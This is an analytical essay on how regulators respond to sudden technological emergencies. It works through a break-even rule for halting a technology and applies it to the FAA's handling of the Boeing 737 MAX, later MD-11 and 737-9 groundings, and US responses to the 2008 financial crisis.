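# Do regulators freeze or overreact in sudden technological emergencies?

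## How to tell freezing from overreacting

When a dangerous technology fails, the law often lets regulators halt it at once. Aviation authorities can ground an aircraft, nuclear regulators can order a reactor offline, and medicines agencies can suspend a vaccine. Lawyers call this an emergency power, meaning legal authority to act before the usual notice, hearing or full review. Officials can misuse it by acting too late or not at all, which policy scholars call underreaction, or by acting so broadly that the remedy does more harm than it prevents, which they call overreaction. Officials responsible for artificial intelligence now face the same choice, with a much shorter record to learn from.

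On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX, then a new model of airliner, crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to revise their flight manuals and let the model keep flying. The agency grounded it only after a second one crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. By contrast, after an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011, Germany's government took the country's oldest reactors offline within days, although no German reactor had failed.

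The American decision may have been a freeze and the German one an overreaction, but speed alone cannot establish this, because a slow response can be prudent and a fast one justified.

### The two errors and their benchmark

Moshe Maor, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, developed much of the academic meaning of both terms. Maor (2014), in *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction*, defines underreaction as a systematically slow or insufficient response to increased risk, or no response at all. Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, quotes the definition of overreaction from Maor's *Policy overreaction* (2012) as policies that impose real or perceived social costs without producing real or perceived benefits. Read literally, that covers only measures that achieve nothing. Maor's later *Strategic Policy Overreaction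 as a Risky Policy Investment* refers instead to costs without "offsetting" benefits. This test is more useful because nearly every emergency measure achieves something.

Here, freezing (or underreaction) means responding too late or doing too little for the risk known at the time, including not responding at all. Overreaction means a response whose harm and expense outweigh its benefits, judged on what was known when officials made it. A well-targeted response is timely, matches the hazard, and changes when the evidence changes.

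"Too late" and "too little" make sense only against some other response that the agency could have chosen. Maor puts this as a formula. Take the benefits of the policy that the government adopted, subtract its costs, and call the result NetU(A), the actual net utility. Do the same for a sufficient and timely response, and call that NetU(C), the counterfactual net utility. The government underreacted if

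NetU(A) − NetU(C) < 0.

Maor adds in a footnote that the same inequality applies to overreaction. The inequality therefore measures how far a policy fell short of a better one, but not whether regulators froze or overreacted. To determine that, one has to check whether the better policy was earlier and stronger than the real one, or later and milder.

It is hard to tell whether regulators froze or overreacted because nobody observes the better policy they could have chosen. Maor concedes in *Disproportionate policy response* that this counterfactual is problematic. Researchers can sometimes use an outside standard instead, as when they compare a country's air quality policy with the World Health Organization's recommendations, but such standards rarely exist for sudden emergencies.

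### Four questions

A workable substitute is to break the comparison into four questions that can usually be answered from the record of a case. The closure of northern Europe's airspace in April 2010, after the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted, illustrates all four.

- Timing: how long after sufficient evidence did the agency act? The aviation authorities hardly hesitated, and average daily flights fell by more than 80 per cent in three days.
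- Fit: did the measure match the hazard? International guidance told aircraft to avoid ash clouds whatever their concentration, so the authorities treated thin haze and dense plume alike.
- Exit: was there a way to end it? The authorities began with no exit condition (a stated test that, once met, ends an emergency measure), and flights resumed only when, five days after the eruption, they divided the sky into three zones of ash concentration.
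- Cost: what did acting cost, and what would not acting have cost? The closure upset the plans of 10 million passengers and cost the industry more than US$1.7 billion, against an unknown number of engine failures that it may have prevented.

Meyer, the source of these figures, calls the closure an overreaction because the authorities overestimated the probability of harm and drew the measure too widely. That seems right about how well the closure fit the risk, but the authorities deserve some credit for how they ended it, since they took only five days to replace a safety rule that had stood for years.

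Reviews of emergencies often overlook the harm done by the countermeasures. Bavli, Sutton and colleagues (2026), in *Incomplete assessments*, examined the *Lancet* medical journal's commission on COVID-19 and 25 articles in the *BMJ*, another medical journal, on the British, Canadian and American responses. Passages on such harm made up less than 1 per cent of the *BMJ* text, and none of those articles weighed costs against benefits. The reviewers were mostly looking for things governments had failed to do, so they would have had trouble finding an overreaction if there was one. The word count measures attention, so it doesn't show that lockdowns or school closures did more harm than good. A review could also make the opposite mistake and count the costs of countermeasures but neglect their effectiveness. Maor, in *The implications of the emerging disproportionate policy perspective*, describes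 overreaction as putting effectiveness far ahead of cost, and underreaction as the reverse.

### Judging officials by what they could have known

Maor's inequality doesn't specify whether to use what officials knew on the day or what an inquiry knew two years later. The difference is large because people who know how an event turned out are bad at imagining not knowing.

Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe it as the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was easier to predict than it was. To measure it, researchers can show two groups the same football game but let only one see the ending. They then ask both groups how likely a home win had been, telling the group that saw the ending to disregard it. The difference between the two estimates is the size of the bias. In a medical example from Roese and Vohs, a doctor finds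 nothing in an X-ray that looks clear to the unaided eye. A later X-ray shows an unmistakable tumour, and a second doctor testifies in court that the first should have seen it all along.

Hindsight bias grows when the outcome has a simple causal explanation. Technological disasters are prone to it because investigators often trace them to one part or one decision, and a warning about that part then stands out from the hundreds of others that came to nothing. Meyer gives the example of the Rwandan genocide, where writers have cited many early warnings that were often vague or not credible when examined closely. Some research suggests that the bias shrinks when people judging a decision consider what else the same facts could have led to, or how else they could have come about.

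Regulators can still learn from an outcome. Roese and Vohs distinguish using later knowledge to plan the next step, which is sensible, from using it to judge an earlier decision, which is a mistake. Courts in many countries try to avoid that mistake by judging defendants on what they could reasonably have known when they acted. By that standard, an agency cannot plead ignorance of a manufacturer's test results if it had the power and a reason to ask for them but never did.

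Knowing the outcome also distorts how people judge caution. When a feared disaster never arrives, the precaution looks foolish, although the danger may have been real at the time and the precaution may even have prevented the disaster. In the 2009 swine flu pandemic, according to Meyer, the World Health Organization forecast the spread of the virus accurately but was slow to recognise and announce that it was no deadlier than ordinary flu, and many countries overreacted as a result. It is reasonable to criticise the slow correction, but the alarm in the first weeks is much easier to defend because the virus was new and its lethality was unknown.

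### When to stop a technology

Suppose a technology has just failed badly and nobody yet knows why. The basic decision rule is to stop it now if the chance of another disaster while waiting, multiplied by the harm that disaster would do, exceeds the cost of stopping for that time. In symbols, stop if

p × H > C,

where p is the chance of another disaster during the waiting period that a stop would prevent, H is the harm, and C is the cost of a stop of the same length. C has to include the dangers that people run into instead. If travellers kept off an aircraft drive, some of them will die on the road.

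In an invented example, a country has several cable cars of one design, and one falls and kills 40 people. Engineers put the chance that the design is at fault at 20 per cent; otherwise the cause was a local maintenance error that threatens nobody else. If the design is at fault, the chance of another fall in the next four weeks is 10 per cent. Laboratory tests will establish the cause for certain in four weeks. Officials count each death as a loss of €5 million, so H is €200 million. Halting every cable car for the four weeks costs €3 million, and dismantling them all, the only fix for a faulty design, costs €60 million.

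Here p is 0.20 × 0.10, or 2 per cent, and p × H is €4 million. That exceeds the €3 million cost of the halt, so the officials should stop the cable cars, even though they think there is an 80 per cent chance that the design is sound. The table also includes the option of dismantling at once.

| Choice today | Loss if the design is sound | Expected loss if the design is at fault | Expected loss overall |
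|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running, act on the result in four weeks | €0 | €80 million | €16 million |
| Halt for four weeks, then act on the result | €3 million | €63 million | €15 million |
| Dismantle now | €60 million | €60 million | €60 million |

Dismantling now is by far the worst choice, because in four cases out of five the officials would destroy sound cable cars. A halt keeps both options open until the laboratory reports its results. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value", which here is the €45 million difference between the last two rows.

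By the same numbers, a reversible measure needs less proof than an irreversible one. A four-week halt is worthwhile once the chance of a design fault passes 15 per cent, but dismantling at once is better than halting and waiting only when that chance passes 95 per cent. The lower threshold applies only while the halt is reversible. A suspension without an exit condition can become a ban, and officials will then have taken an irreversible measure on evidence that justified only a temporary one.

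Waiting for information can also be a reason to leave a technology running, at least briefly. If the example is changed so that the laboratory will report tomorrow and any halt, however short, costs an extra €1 million for inspections before restarting, the officials should wait the day. One more day of service carries an expected harm of about €0.14 million, while halting today has a four-in-five chance of wasting the €1 million. Waiting makes sense when the answer is close and could change the decision, and becomes harder to justify with each week the answer is delayed.

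The obvious objection to the rule is that p is mostly guesswork after a single accident. Officials can partly get around this by first working out the break-even probability, C divided by H, which is 1.5 per cent for the cable cars. It is often easier to argue about whether a risk is above or below the break-even probability than to estimate its exact size. The FAA made a numerical estimate of the risk after the first 737 MAX crash, so regulators can make such estimates in practice.

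The rule is harder to apply when H is enormous, because then almost any p justifies a stop. Some policymakers accept that conclusion under the precautionary principle. *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction* describes this principle in a footnote as requiring a serious response to even a small risk of catastrophe. Others reply that multiplying a guess at p by a guess at H can justify anything. The rule cannot resolve that dispute, though the two sides have less to disagree about when a stop is short and reversible than when it is permanent.

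### Emergency response and later reform

Governments respond to a disaster in two stages. In the emergency response, agencies act during the crisis, which can last from hours to months. In the later reform, legislators pass lasting laws. Judging the two stages together can hide opposite errors, because a government can freeze during the crisis and overreact in the reform.

Meyer notes that one case may contain both underreaction and overreaction at different times, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 come close to this pattern. American authorities had underestimated the threat beforehand. Estimates from 2014 of what the war on terror then cost the United States ranged from $1.6 trillion for military operations alone to $4.4 trillion in total, which Meyer considers plainly out of proportion to the risk. The swing may have happened partly because a visible failure discredits the people who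 were calm and promotes those who had warned, whether or not they are better forecasters. Maor (2019) argues in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* that elected leaders sometimes underreact on purpose to escape blame, and that this may lead them to overreact on purpose later.

Emergency measures should also be judged more leniently than the legislation that follows. In the first days officials know little, so a crude measure is excusable if they refine it as they learn. Legislators writing a statute a year later have had time for an inquiry, and a statute is usually much harder to undo than an emergency order.

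### The choice of cases

The 737 MAX crashes, the 2008 financial crisis, COVID-19 and the nuclear decisions after Fukushima are useful to compare because in each case officials faced a sudden shock and left a detailed public record of what they knew and when. Some also allow a comparison between authorities that faced the same event, as Germany, Japan and the United States did with Fukushima. The first emergency orders against AI products are smaller and less well documented, but they are the closest precedents for a sudden AI incident.

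The older cases are all famous disasters, so they cannot show how often regulators freeze. Meyer chose cases partly by how much news coverage they had received, called them the "more visible fruits", and acknowledged that hidden or forgotten failures may well exist. Choosing famous cases leaves out agencies that prevented an accident by acting early and never made the news, and agencies that ignored a warning but had no accident. The famous cases can still show how a particular decision went wrong and, where several authorities faced the same event, what the better ones did differently. Estimating how often regulators freeze would require the agencies' files on all the warnings that were not followed by a disaster.

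## The Boeing 737 MAX: flying after one crash, grounded after two

The 737 MAX was the newest version of Boeing's 737 airliner, and both crashes began with a fault in one piece of its flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The aircraft had larger engines than the previous model, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in certain flight conditions. Boeing developed MCAS to correct this, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Preliminary Investigative Findings* (2020).

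MCAS read the aircraft's angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep while the wing flaps were retracted, the software tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Because MCAS relied on a single sensor, one falsely high reading was enough to make it push the nose down, and it could do so repeatedly while the pilots struggled to climb.

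Most pilots had never heard of MCAS. Boeing left it out of the flight manual, with the FAA's approval, because it wanted pilots of older 737s to need as little retraining as possible. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* of September 2020 describes a simulator test in late 2012 in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots recognise and react to this kind of failure in four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that the company told the FAA or the airlines about it.

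### Lion Air and the directive to pilots

Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to operators made without the usual public consultation. It changed the flight manual to remind pilots of the existing procedure for a "runaway stabilizer", in which the tail surface moves without a command from the crew. The FAA already knew that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down, and had decided that the permanent remedy was a new design. It intended the directive as a temporary measure until Boeing produced one.

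This was a sensible measure for the first few weeks. The agency had identified the hazard within nine days and given pilots a way to stop it. Its weakness was that it relied on pilots reacting in time.

On 27 November Boeing officials met the American Airlines pilots' union, whose members were angry that nobody had told them about MCAS. The officials denied that a single failure could bring down the aircraft, because they counted a trained pilot as part of the system. One expected the new software in "maybe six weeks-ish". The FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, also counted on pilots. When committee staff later asked whether the single sensor and the lack of a risk assessment for Boeing's changes to MCAS had worried him, he said they had not, since the cockpit design had always relied on pilots to intervene.

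### The forecast of 15 crashes

On 3 December FAA engineers estimated how many more crashes the fault would cause, and on 11 December a review board in the agency's Seattle office considered the estimate. The engineers used the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), the FAA's standard method for calculating the risk from a safety problem in airliners already in service. The agency uses it to decide whether a condition is unsafe and how to respond, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022).

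Officials wrote on the board's form that repeated nose-down commands from one faulty sensor could make the aircraft hard to control and lead to "possible impact with terrain". The U.S. House of Representatives later printed the form in a hearing record.

The engineers assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS misfired, and that the fleet would be 4,800 aircraft with a life that the committee gives as 30 years. Even with the directive in force, they forecast more than 15 fatal crashes if nobody fixed the software. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* puts the forecast at 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths. That was 770 times the FAA's guideline of 0.02 crashes for a fleet. However, a result above the guideline obliged the agency only to issue a directive, which it had done a month earlier.

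Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, made the projected 15 crashes central to his criticism of the FAA. That figure assumes Boeing would never repair the aircraft. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, so the relevant risk for its decision was the chance of a crash before then. The following calculation is a rough reconstruction, not the FAA's own.

- 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years make 144,000 aircraft-years. Dividing by 15.4 gives one crash for about every 9,400 aircraft-years.
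- The world fleet in March 2019 was 387 aircraft. From 11 December to the end of July is 232 days, so a fleet of that size would fly about 246 aircraft-years.
- Dividing 246 by 9,400 gives a chance of about 2.6 per cent.

The fleet was smaller than 387 in December and would have been larger by July, so the errors roughly cancel. A 2.6 per cent chance of a crash is high for an airliner, but officials relying on their own numbers could understandably have accepted it for a few months while a software update was on its way.

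The problem with the forecast was that it depended on an assumption about crews. The same arithmetic implies that MCAS would misfire two or three times worldwide before the fix arrived, and that 99 crews in 100 would save the aircraft. If the chance of a crash is proportional to the share of crews who fail, as it normally is in estimates of this kind, it changes as follows.

| Crews that fail to react properly | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash by the end of July 2019 |
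|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 23% |
| 1 in 4 | 385 | 48% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 73% |

Nobody knew in December 2018 which row was right. Boeing's test pilot and the Lion Air crew had both failed, but the pilot was one person and the crew had not seen the new instructions. A careful analyst could still have said that the evidence did not support the figure of one in 100 and that the answer might be ten or twenty-five times worse.

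Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told the newspaper that he needed the same kind of estimate for a different TARAM analysis. The FAA pilots he consulted gave widely varying answers, so he picked an average and settled on one in 100. He complained that the method makes a judgement look like a measurement.

The National Academies panel, which Congress had ordered to review TARAM, asked the FAA to account for uncertain inputs and gather real data on how crews behave. It also learned that the agency had only one recognised expert in the method and no formal training in it. The FAA refused to discuss the MAX analysis with the panel, so it remains unclear where the figure for MAX crews came from.

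### From December to March

The FAA had several chances to revisit the assumption over the next three months. On 17 December, six days after the review board met, Boeing gave the agency a presentation on how it had developed MCAS. According to the slides, Boeing's engineers had not analysed what a false reading from a single sensor would do, had not redone their failure assessment after changing MCAS during flight tests, and had treated repeated activations as no worse than one. Boeing concluded that it had broken no rule, and FAA staff reached the same conclusion in a draft review dated 8 February 2019.

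If MCAS met every regulation and still helped bring down an airliner, then complying with them was no assurance that the next flight would be safe, and compliance was the wrong thing to check. The committee uses a similar point to argue for reforming certification, but the same fact was also a reason to distrust the estimate in use at the time.

Senior FAA officials may not have known how much depended on the MAX forecast. Bahrami told committee staff that he knew the TARAM process but not the details of the MAX analysis. The FAA would not say which senior officials had known about the forecast. On 14 February Bahrami briefed DeFazio, and the FAA described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off".

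Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, so the number of people exposed to the fault kept growing. On 30 January it proposed that pilots moving to the MAX should learn about the revised MCAS from written material, the lightest form of training. On 1 March an FAA official questioned whether that was enough, but agreed to evaluate the proposal in a simulator session scheduled for 13 March.

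### Three days in March

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on Sunday 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off. On Monday the FAA told other countries' authorities that it had no data on which to base conclusions or action. By Tuesday China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and several others had grounded the MAX. That evening the FAA's acting administrator, Dan Elwell, said that the agency's review showed no basis for grounding.

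Some of the FAA's own engineers recommended grounding the aircraft during the investigation because the two crashes looked alike, Shepardson reported for Reuters, citing a 2023 review by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general. Officials at headquarters and in Seattle decided against it. On 12 March an engineer drafted a risk estimate that exceeded the agency's guideline by more than 13 times. One official noted that it suggested a 25 per cent chance of an accident within 60 days. The engineer never finished the draft and managers never reviewed it, because the detailed flight data had not arrived.

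If the 25 per cent risk of an accident over 60 days was the same every day, the chance of getting through three days without one was 0.75 raised to the power 3/60, or about 0.986. Waiting three days therefore carried a risk of about 1.4 per cent, half the risk that the December forecast implied for almost eight months.

The real risk in those three days was probably lower, since other countries were grounding their aircraft by the hour and US airlines operated only 74 of the 387. Officials also could not have used the estimate before the engineer drafted it. They therefore chose to wait for about one day after the estimate existed, at a risk of roughly half a per cent.

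The FAA says it wanted flight data before acting, and the inspector general found support for this in the agency's emails. According to the inspector general's findings, as quoted by the aviation news site AVweb, the FAA received preliminary data on 11 March, but they were too coarse to compare with the Lion Air record. Officials were also hearing that the aircraft's configuration at the time of the crash might rule out MCAS. Shepardson adds that officials were frustrated to see foreign authorities ground the MAX before anyone had data linking the two accidents.

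On Wednesday morning Boeing called Bahrami with new evidence. It had compared the flight paths of the Ethiopian and Lion Air aircraft and found them similar. Investigators at the crash site had also found a flap actuator, the device that moves the wing flaps, in the retracted position. MCAS works only with the flaps retracted, so the finding removed the main reason to doubt that MCAS was involved. Bahrami walked to Elwell's office and told him they needed to ground the fleet. The order came at 3 p.m. on 13 March.

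The evidence the FAA was waiting for arrived within three days and changed its decision. But the FAA could have grounded the MAX on Sunday and lifted the order on Wednesday if the evidence had not supported it.

The agency could also see, without a flight recorder, that something was wrong with its forecast. At the December rate, the chance of another MCAS crash by 10 March was about 1 per cent. Either an unlikely event had occurred, the second crash was unrelated, or the agency had badly underestimated the danger. Because it could not yet tell which was true, it had good reason to ground the aircraft briefly. The engineer's draft estimate put the danger at around 40 times the December rate.

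Foreign authorities had no better data than the FAA and did not know the cause. They grounded the plane because a new model had crashed twice in under five months, and they accepted that they might be wrong. They were right to require less proof for a temporary measure, whereas the FAA wanted evidence of a common cause before it would take any step.

The FAA's procedures left much to engineers' judgement, and the inspector general did not accuse the agency of breaking them. HSToday, a homeland-security news site, lists seven recommendations from the review, including that the FAA should document how it makes urgent decisions such as grounding a fleet. In March 2019 officials had no such documentation of how much evidence was enough, or of who should decide when engineers and managers disagreed.

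### Twenty months on the ground

The FAA called its order temporary, and many people expected a software update to end it quickly. Instead it lasted until 18 November 2020.

Part of the reason is that reviewers found other problems to fix that had nothing to do with either crash. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists the final conditions for ending the grounding, which went well beyond the software. They comprised four design changes, including rerouting the wires that control the stabilizer, followed by a sensor test and a readiness flight for each aircraft. The FAA also checked the design changes itself, work it had commonly delegated to Boeing before.

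These were good exit conditions because anyone could tell whether an aircraft met them. They were much less useful for predicting when the grounding would end, because officials set them as they went along, so airlines and Boeing could not plan for them. A fixed end date would have been worse. In November 2018 Boeing had guessed six weeks, and the FAA had counted on July 2019. An order that expired on either date would have put a dangerous aircraft back in the air.

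The expected repair date was another weak input in the December forecast. Had the MAX kept flying until the actual repair date, the risk would have been about 8 per cent, even using the FAA's own crew figure and assuming no further deliveries. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the agency, since the repair took longer partly because the second crash had made everyone more thorough.

It is disputed whether the tests were as strict as they looked. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. If so, the company interfered with the measurement of a reaction time that the FAA had guessed in 2018. The report does not show that the repaired aircraft was unsafe, but it weakens the case that the FAA's checks were independent.

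### Two later groundings

The FAA has since stopped two other Boeing types, and both times it acted on less evidence than it had demanded in March 2019.

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. FLYING magazine reported no serious injuries and said that the plug had been badly installed. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. On 24 January, the FAA (2024) approved an inspection and maintenance procedure, and any aircraft that passed could fly again. The agency also refused to let Boeing expand MAX production. Grounding aircraft until they pass inspection suits an assembly fault well, because mechanics can check each aircraft for it.

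The MD-11 is a closer match to the MAX, because people died and the cause was unknown. On 4 November 2025, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 cargo jet and the pylon holding it to the wing came off during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. UPS stopped flying the type on 7 November, and the FAA grounded it worldwide on 8 November (Godlewski, FLYING).

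The FAA took four days to ground the MD-11, one more than it had taken after the Ethiopian crash, but it required different evidence before acting. Its directive, quoted by FreightWaves, relied on a finding that the unsafe condition was "likely to exist or develop" in other aircraft of the same design, and the agency did not wait to learn the cause. Broderick (2025), in *MD-11 Fleet Grounded While UPS Probe Continues*, notes that the order gave investigators time while removing the risk of a repeat. A week later the FAA extended it to the DC-10 and MD-10, which have a similar pylon, and called the wider order an interim measure, according to AVweb's *FAA Expands MD-11 Grounding to DC-10 and MD-10*.

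Lessons from the MAX probably don't explain all of this. An engine falling off is plainly a structural failure, while a software fault leaves no broken part to see. Boeing had recommended halting MD-11 flights, and UPS and FedEx had stopped flying them before the FAA acted. The MD-11 was also an old freighter, so grounding it disrupted parcel deliveries rather than travel for millions of passengers.

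Ending the grounding was harder, because the aircraft needed a repair as well as an inspection. In April 2026 Morgan McGarvey, the member of Congress for Louisville, asked the FAA in a letter to ground the aircraft permanently (McGarvey 2026). The FAA instead approved a repair developed by Boeing. FedEx made a test flight on 9 May 2026, according to the aviation blog Flying411 (2026), and then returned the MD-11 to service. The German aviation site aero.de reported that the grounding had hurt FedEx's fourth-quarter business (*MD-11-Grounding belastet Fedex*, 2026). UPS retired its MD-11s.

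The quick response in November 2025 also followed a long failure to act. Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*, reports that Boeing had recommended detailed inspections of the bearing in the engine mount years before the crash. UPS never required them, which it says was because Boeing had wrongly told operators that a failed bearing would not endanger the aircraft. Boeing and FAA officials admitted at hearings in May 2026 that they had misunderstood the risk. As of July, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, did not expect to publish its final report before late 2026 or early 2027.

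So the FAA appears to have become quicker at grounding an aircraft after a disaster, but not obviously better at estimating danger beforehand. An inspector general's report on smoke from the MAX's engines supports this. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* quotes accident investigators who thought the agency's risk assessment "relied too heavily on human judgement", the same fault the National Academies found in TARAM.

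| Aircraft | What happened | Time until the FAA grounded it | What ended the grounding | Time on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Two crashes, 346 deaths | 19 weeks after the first crash, 3 days after the second | Redesign, then a test of each aircraft | 20 months |
| 737-9 MAX | Door plug blew out, no deaths | 1 day | Inspection of each aircraft | Under 3 weeks until the FAA approved the procedure |
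| MD-11 | One crash, 15 deaths | 4 days | Inspection and repair of each aircraft | About 6 months until the first test flight |

### The four questions

- Timing: the FAA acted too late, and the delay that mattered began in December. By 17 December it had a forecast that depended on how crews react, and a list of things Boeing had not analysed. It then took 12 weeks and another crash to ground the fleet. The three days in March were a smaller error, and the conflicting evidence partly excuses them. The agency did not know about Boeing's simulator test, but it had the power and a strong reason to ask for such results.
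- Fit: the November directive matched the hazard only if pilots could react in time, which nobody had checked. Putting a few dozen ordinary airline crews in a simulator would have tested the assumption within weeks. The FAA also had options short of a grounding, such as compulsory simulator training or a pause in deliveries. The March grounding did fit the hazard, because it stopped every aircraft that carried the faulty software.
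- Exit: the agency ended the grounding by a clear test of each aircraft, but took a long time to settle what the test was.
- Cost: the grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to Shepardson. Stopping the fleet in December would have added three months to a grounding that came anyway, or about $3 billion at the average monthly rate, and probably less because the fleet was smaller. By the FAA's figures, waiting until July carried an expected loss of about five lives (2.6 per cent of the 190 or so deaths it forecast per crash), so a stop would have looked out of proportion under the rule of weighing p × H against C. With one crew in four failing, the expected loss was about 125. The second crash killed 157.

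## The 2008 financial crisis: slow to see it, then everything at once

The FAA misjudged the 737 MAX because its forecast depended on a guess about how pilots would react. American financial supervisors made a comparable mistake in 2007. They had a fair idea of how much money homeowners would fail to repay, but misjudged how the people who lent to banks would react.

### How a run on short-term funding works

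A bank borrows for short periods and lends for long ones. Suppose a bank has $1,000 of mortgage loans and bonds. Its shareholders put in $40, which is its capital, and it borrowed the other $960 overnight from lenders who decide each morning whether to lend again. The bank will collect the full $1,000 if it can wait for its own borrowers to repay, but only $950 if it has to sell in a hurry.

Suppose lenders who are owed $900 ask for their money back. The bank must sell $947 of its assets to pay them, which leaves $53 to cover the last $60 of debt. The remaining lenders take the whole loss. So even a lender who thinks the bank is sound should withdraw if the others seem about to, and once enough lenders reason this way there is a run.

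Deposit insurance had mostly ended runs by ordinary savers. But by 2007 investment banks were borrowing heavily from uninsured professional lenders. These included money market funds, which buy short-term debt and promise savers they can always withdraw every dollar they put in.

A central bank can stop a run on a sound bank by lending it the $960, so the bank doesn't have to sell anything. But if the assets are really worth only $930, the bank is insolvent, and a loan only delays its failure unless somebody also supplies new capital. During a run, officials often cannot tell whether a bank is sound, because nobody is buying its assets and the assets therefore have no reliable price.

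### 2007 to August 2008: losses that seemed contained

In 2007 more Americans with weak credit records stopped repaying their home loans, known as subprime mortgages. In March Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank), told Congress that the effect on the wider economy seemed "likely to be contained". That was defensible if he considered only the loans, since even a few hundred billion dollars of losses was small compared with the stock market. But banks and investment funds had borrowed short-term to buy many of these loans, and their lenders could not tell who held the bad ones. In August the lenders began to pull back from all the banks and funds.

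The Fed responded with cheaper and longer loans to banks but did much less about their capital. Large banks kept paying dividends through 2007 and most of 2008. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), raised its dividend in January 2008. A $10 dividend would reduce the invented bank's cushion by a quarter.

Supervisors had some reason to hesitate. A bank that cuts its dividend when others don't signals to its lenders that it is in trouble, and may start a run. But supervisors could have told every large bank to cut dividends at once, which would have carried no such signal and would not have required knowing which banks were weak. The Fed tightened its guidance on dividends in February 2009, after taxpayers had supplied the banks with new capital.

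On 16 March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns sold itself to JPMorgan Chase after its lenders pulled out within days, and the Fed helped to finance the sale. Officials then had six months to prepare for the next case. Two Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, spent some of that time drafting a plan to buy $500 billion of mortgage assets. But officials did not get a legal procedure for winding down a large investment bank. They may be right that Congress would have refused one before a disaster, but they did not test this.

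### September 2008: one failure and several rescues

Lehman's lenders withdrew in the second week of September. Officials spent a weekend looking for a buyer, found none, and let the firm file for bankruptcy on 15 September. A day later the Fed lent $85 billion to American International Group (AIG), an insurer that had sold other firms protection against losses on mortgage bonds. The table gives the legal basis for each step.

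| Step | Legal power | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers goes bankrupt, 15 September | The Fed said it had none, because the law required collateral that Lehman lacked | Bankruptcy court |
| Fed lends to AIG, 16 September | Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, for loans to firms other than banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances" | AIG repaid, and the Treasury sold its last shares in December 2012 |
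| SEC bans short selling of financial stocks, 18 September | Section 12(k)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act | Lapsed on 8 October |
| Treasury guarantees money market funds, 19 September | A 1934 law on stabilising the dollar's exchange rate | Expired after one year |

The Fed's explanation for not rescuing Lehman is still disputed. Section 13(3) required security for a loan, and Bernanke said that Lehman did not have enough. The economist Laurence Ball, who spent years studying the records, concluded that Lehman had enough to borrow what it needed and that officials had not examined the question at the time. If Ball is right, they chose to let Lehman fail and found the legal reason later. If Bernanke is right, they had learned from Bear Stearns six months earlier that they might lack the legal power to lend. Either way, letting Lehman fail with no plan for its lenders was the clearest underreaction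 of that month.

The damage spread through those lenders. The Reserve Primary Fund, a large money market fund, held $785 million of Lehman's debt, and on 16 September it announced that its shares were worth less than a dollar. Investors pulled hundreds of billions of dollars out of similar funds within days. The Treasury guaranteed the funds with money that Congress had set aside in 1934 to defend the currency. This stretched the law, and Congress soon forbade the Treasury to do it again. But the guarantee worked very well. Investors no longer had a reason to leave before the others, so withdrawals slowed. The Treasury never paid a claim, and it collected about $1.2 billion in fees from the funds.

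### The ban on short selling

A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and hopes to buy it back more cheaply before returning it. Regulators feared that short sellers could start a bank run by driving down a bank's share price. Britain's regulator, the Financial Services Authority, argued that falling share prices would put pressure on a bank's funding and so create a "self-fulfilling loop", according to a passage quoted in *Short Selling Bans and Bank Stability*.

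On 18 September the British regulator banned short sales in 32 financial stocks. That evening the SEC followed with a ban on 797. It wrote the order so hastily that it gave the number as 799, and it left the exchanges to correct the list. They added financial firms that the SEC had overlooked, and General Motors and General Electric, which had large finance arms. Eight companies asked to be removed. *Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2013) suggests that some of the eight earned money from short sales themselves and feared looking hypocritical.

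Boehmer and colleagues paired 727 banned stocks with 727 stocks of similar size and trading volume that the SEC never banned. They compared the stocks in each pair before, during and after the ban, so that market-wide effects would cancel out.

- Short selling of the largest banned stocks fell by about 77 per cent, so the ban did what it ordered.
- Trading became more expensive. For the largest stocks the effective spread, which is the cost of buying and then selling again, was 0.76 per cent during the ban and 0.29 per cent outside it. For the matching stocks the figures were 0.30 and 0.23. The ban therefore added about 0.4 percentage points, or $40 on a $10,000 purchase and sale. With further controls the estimate is 0.35 points.
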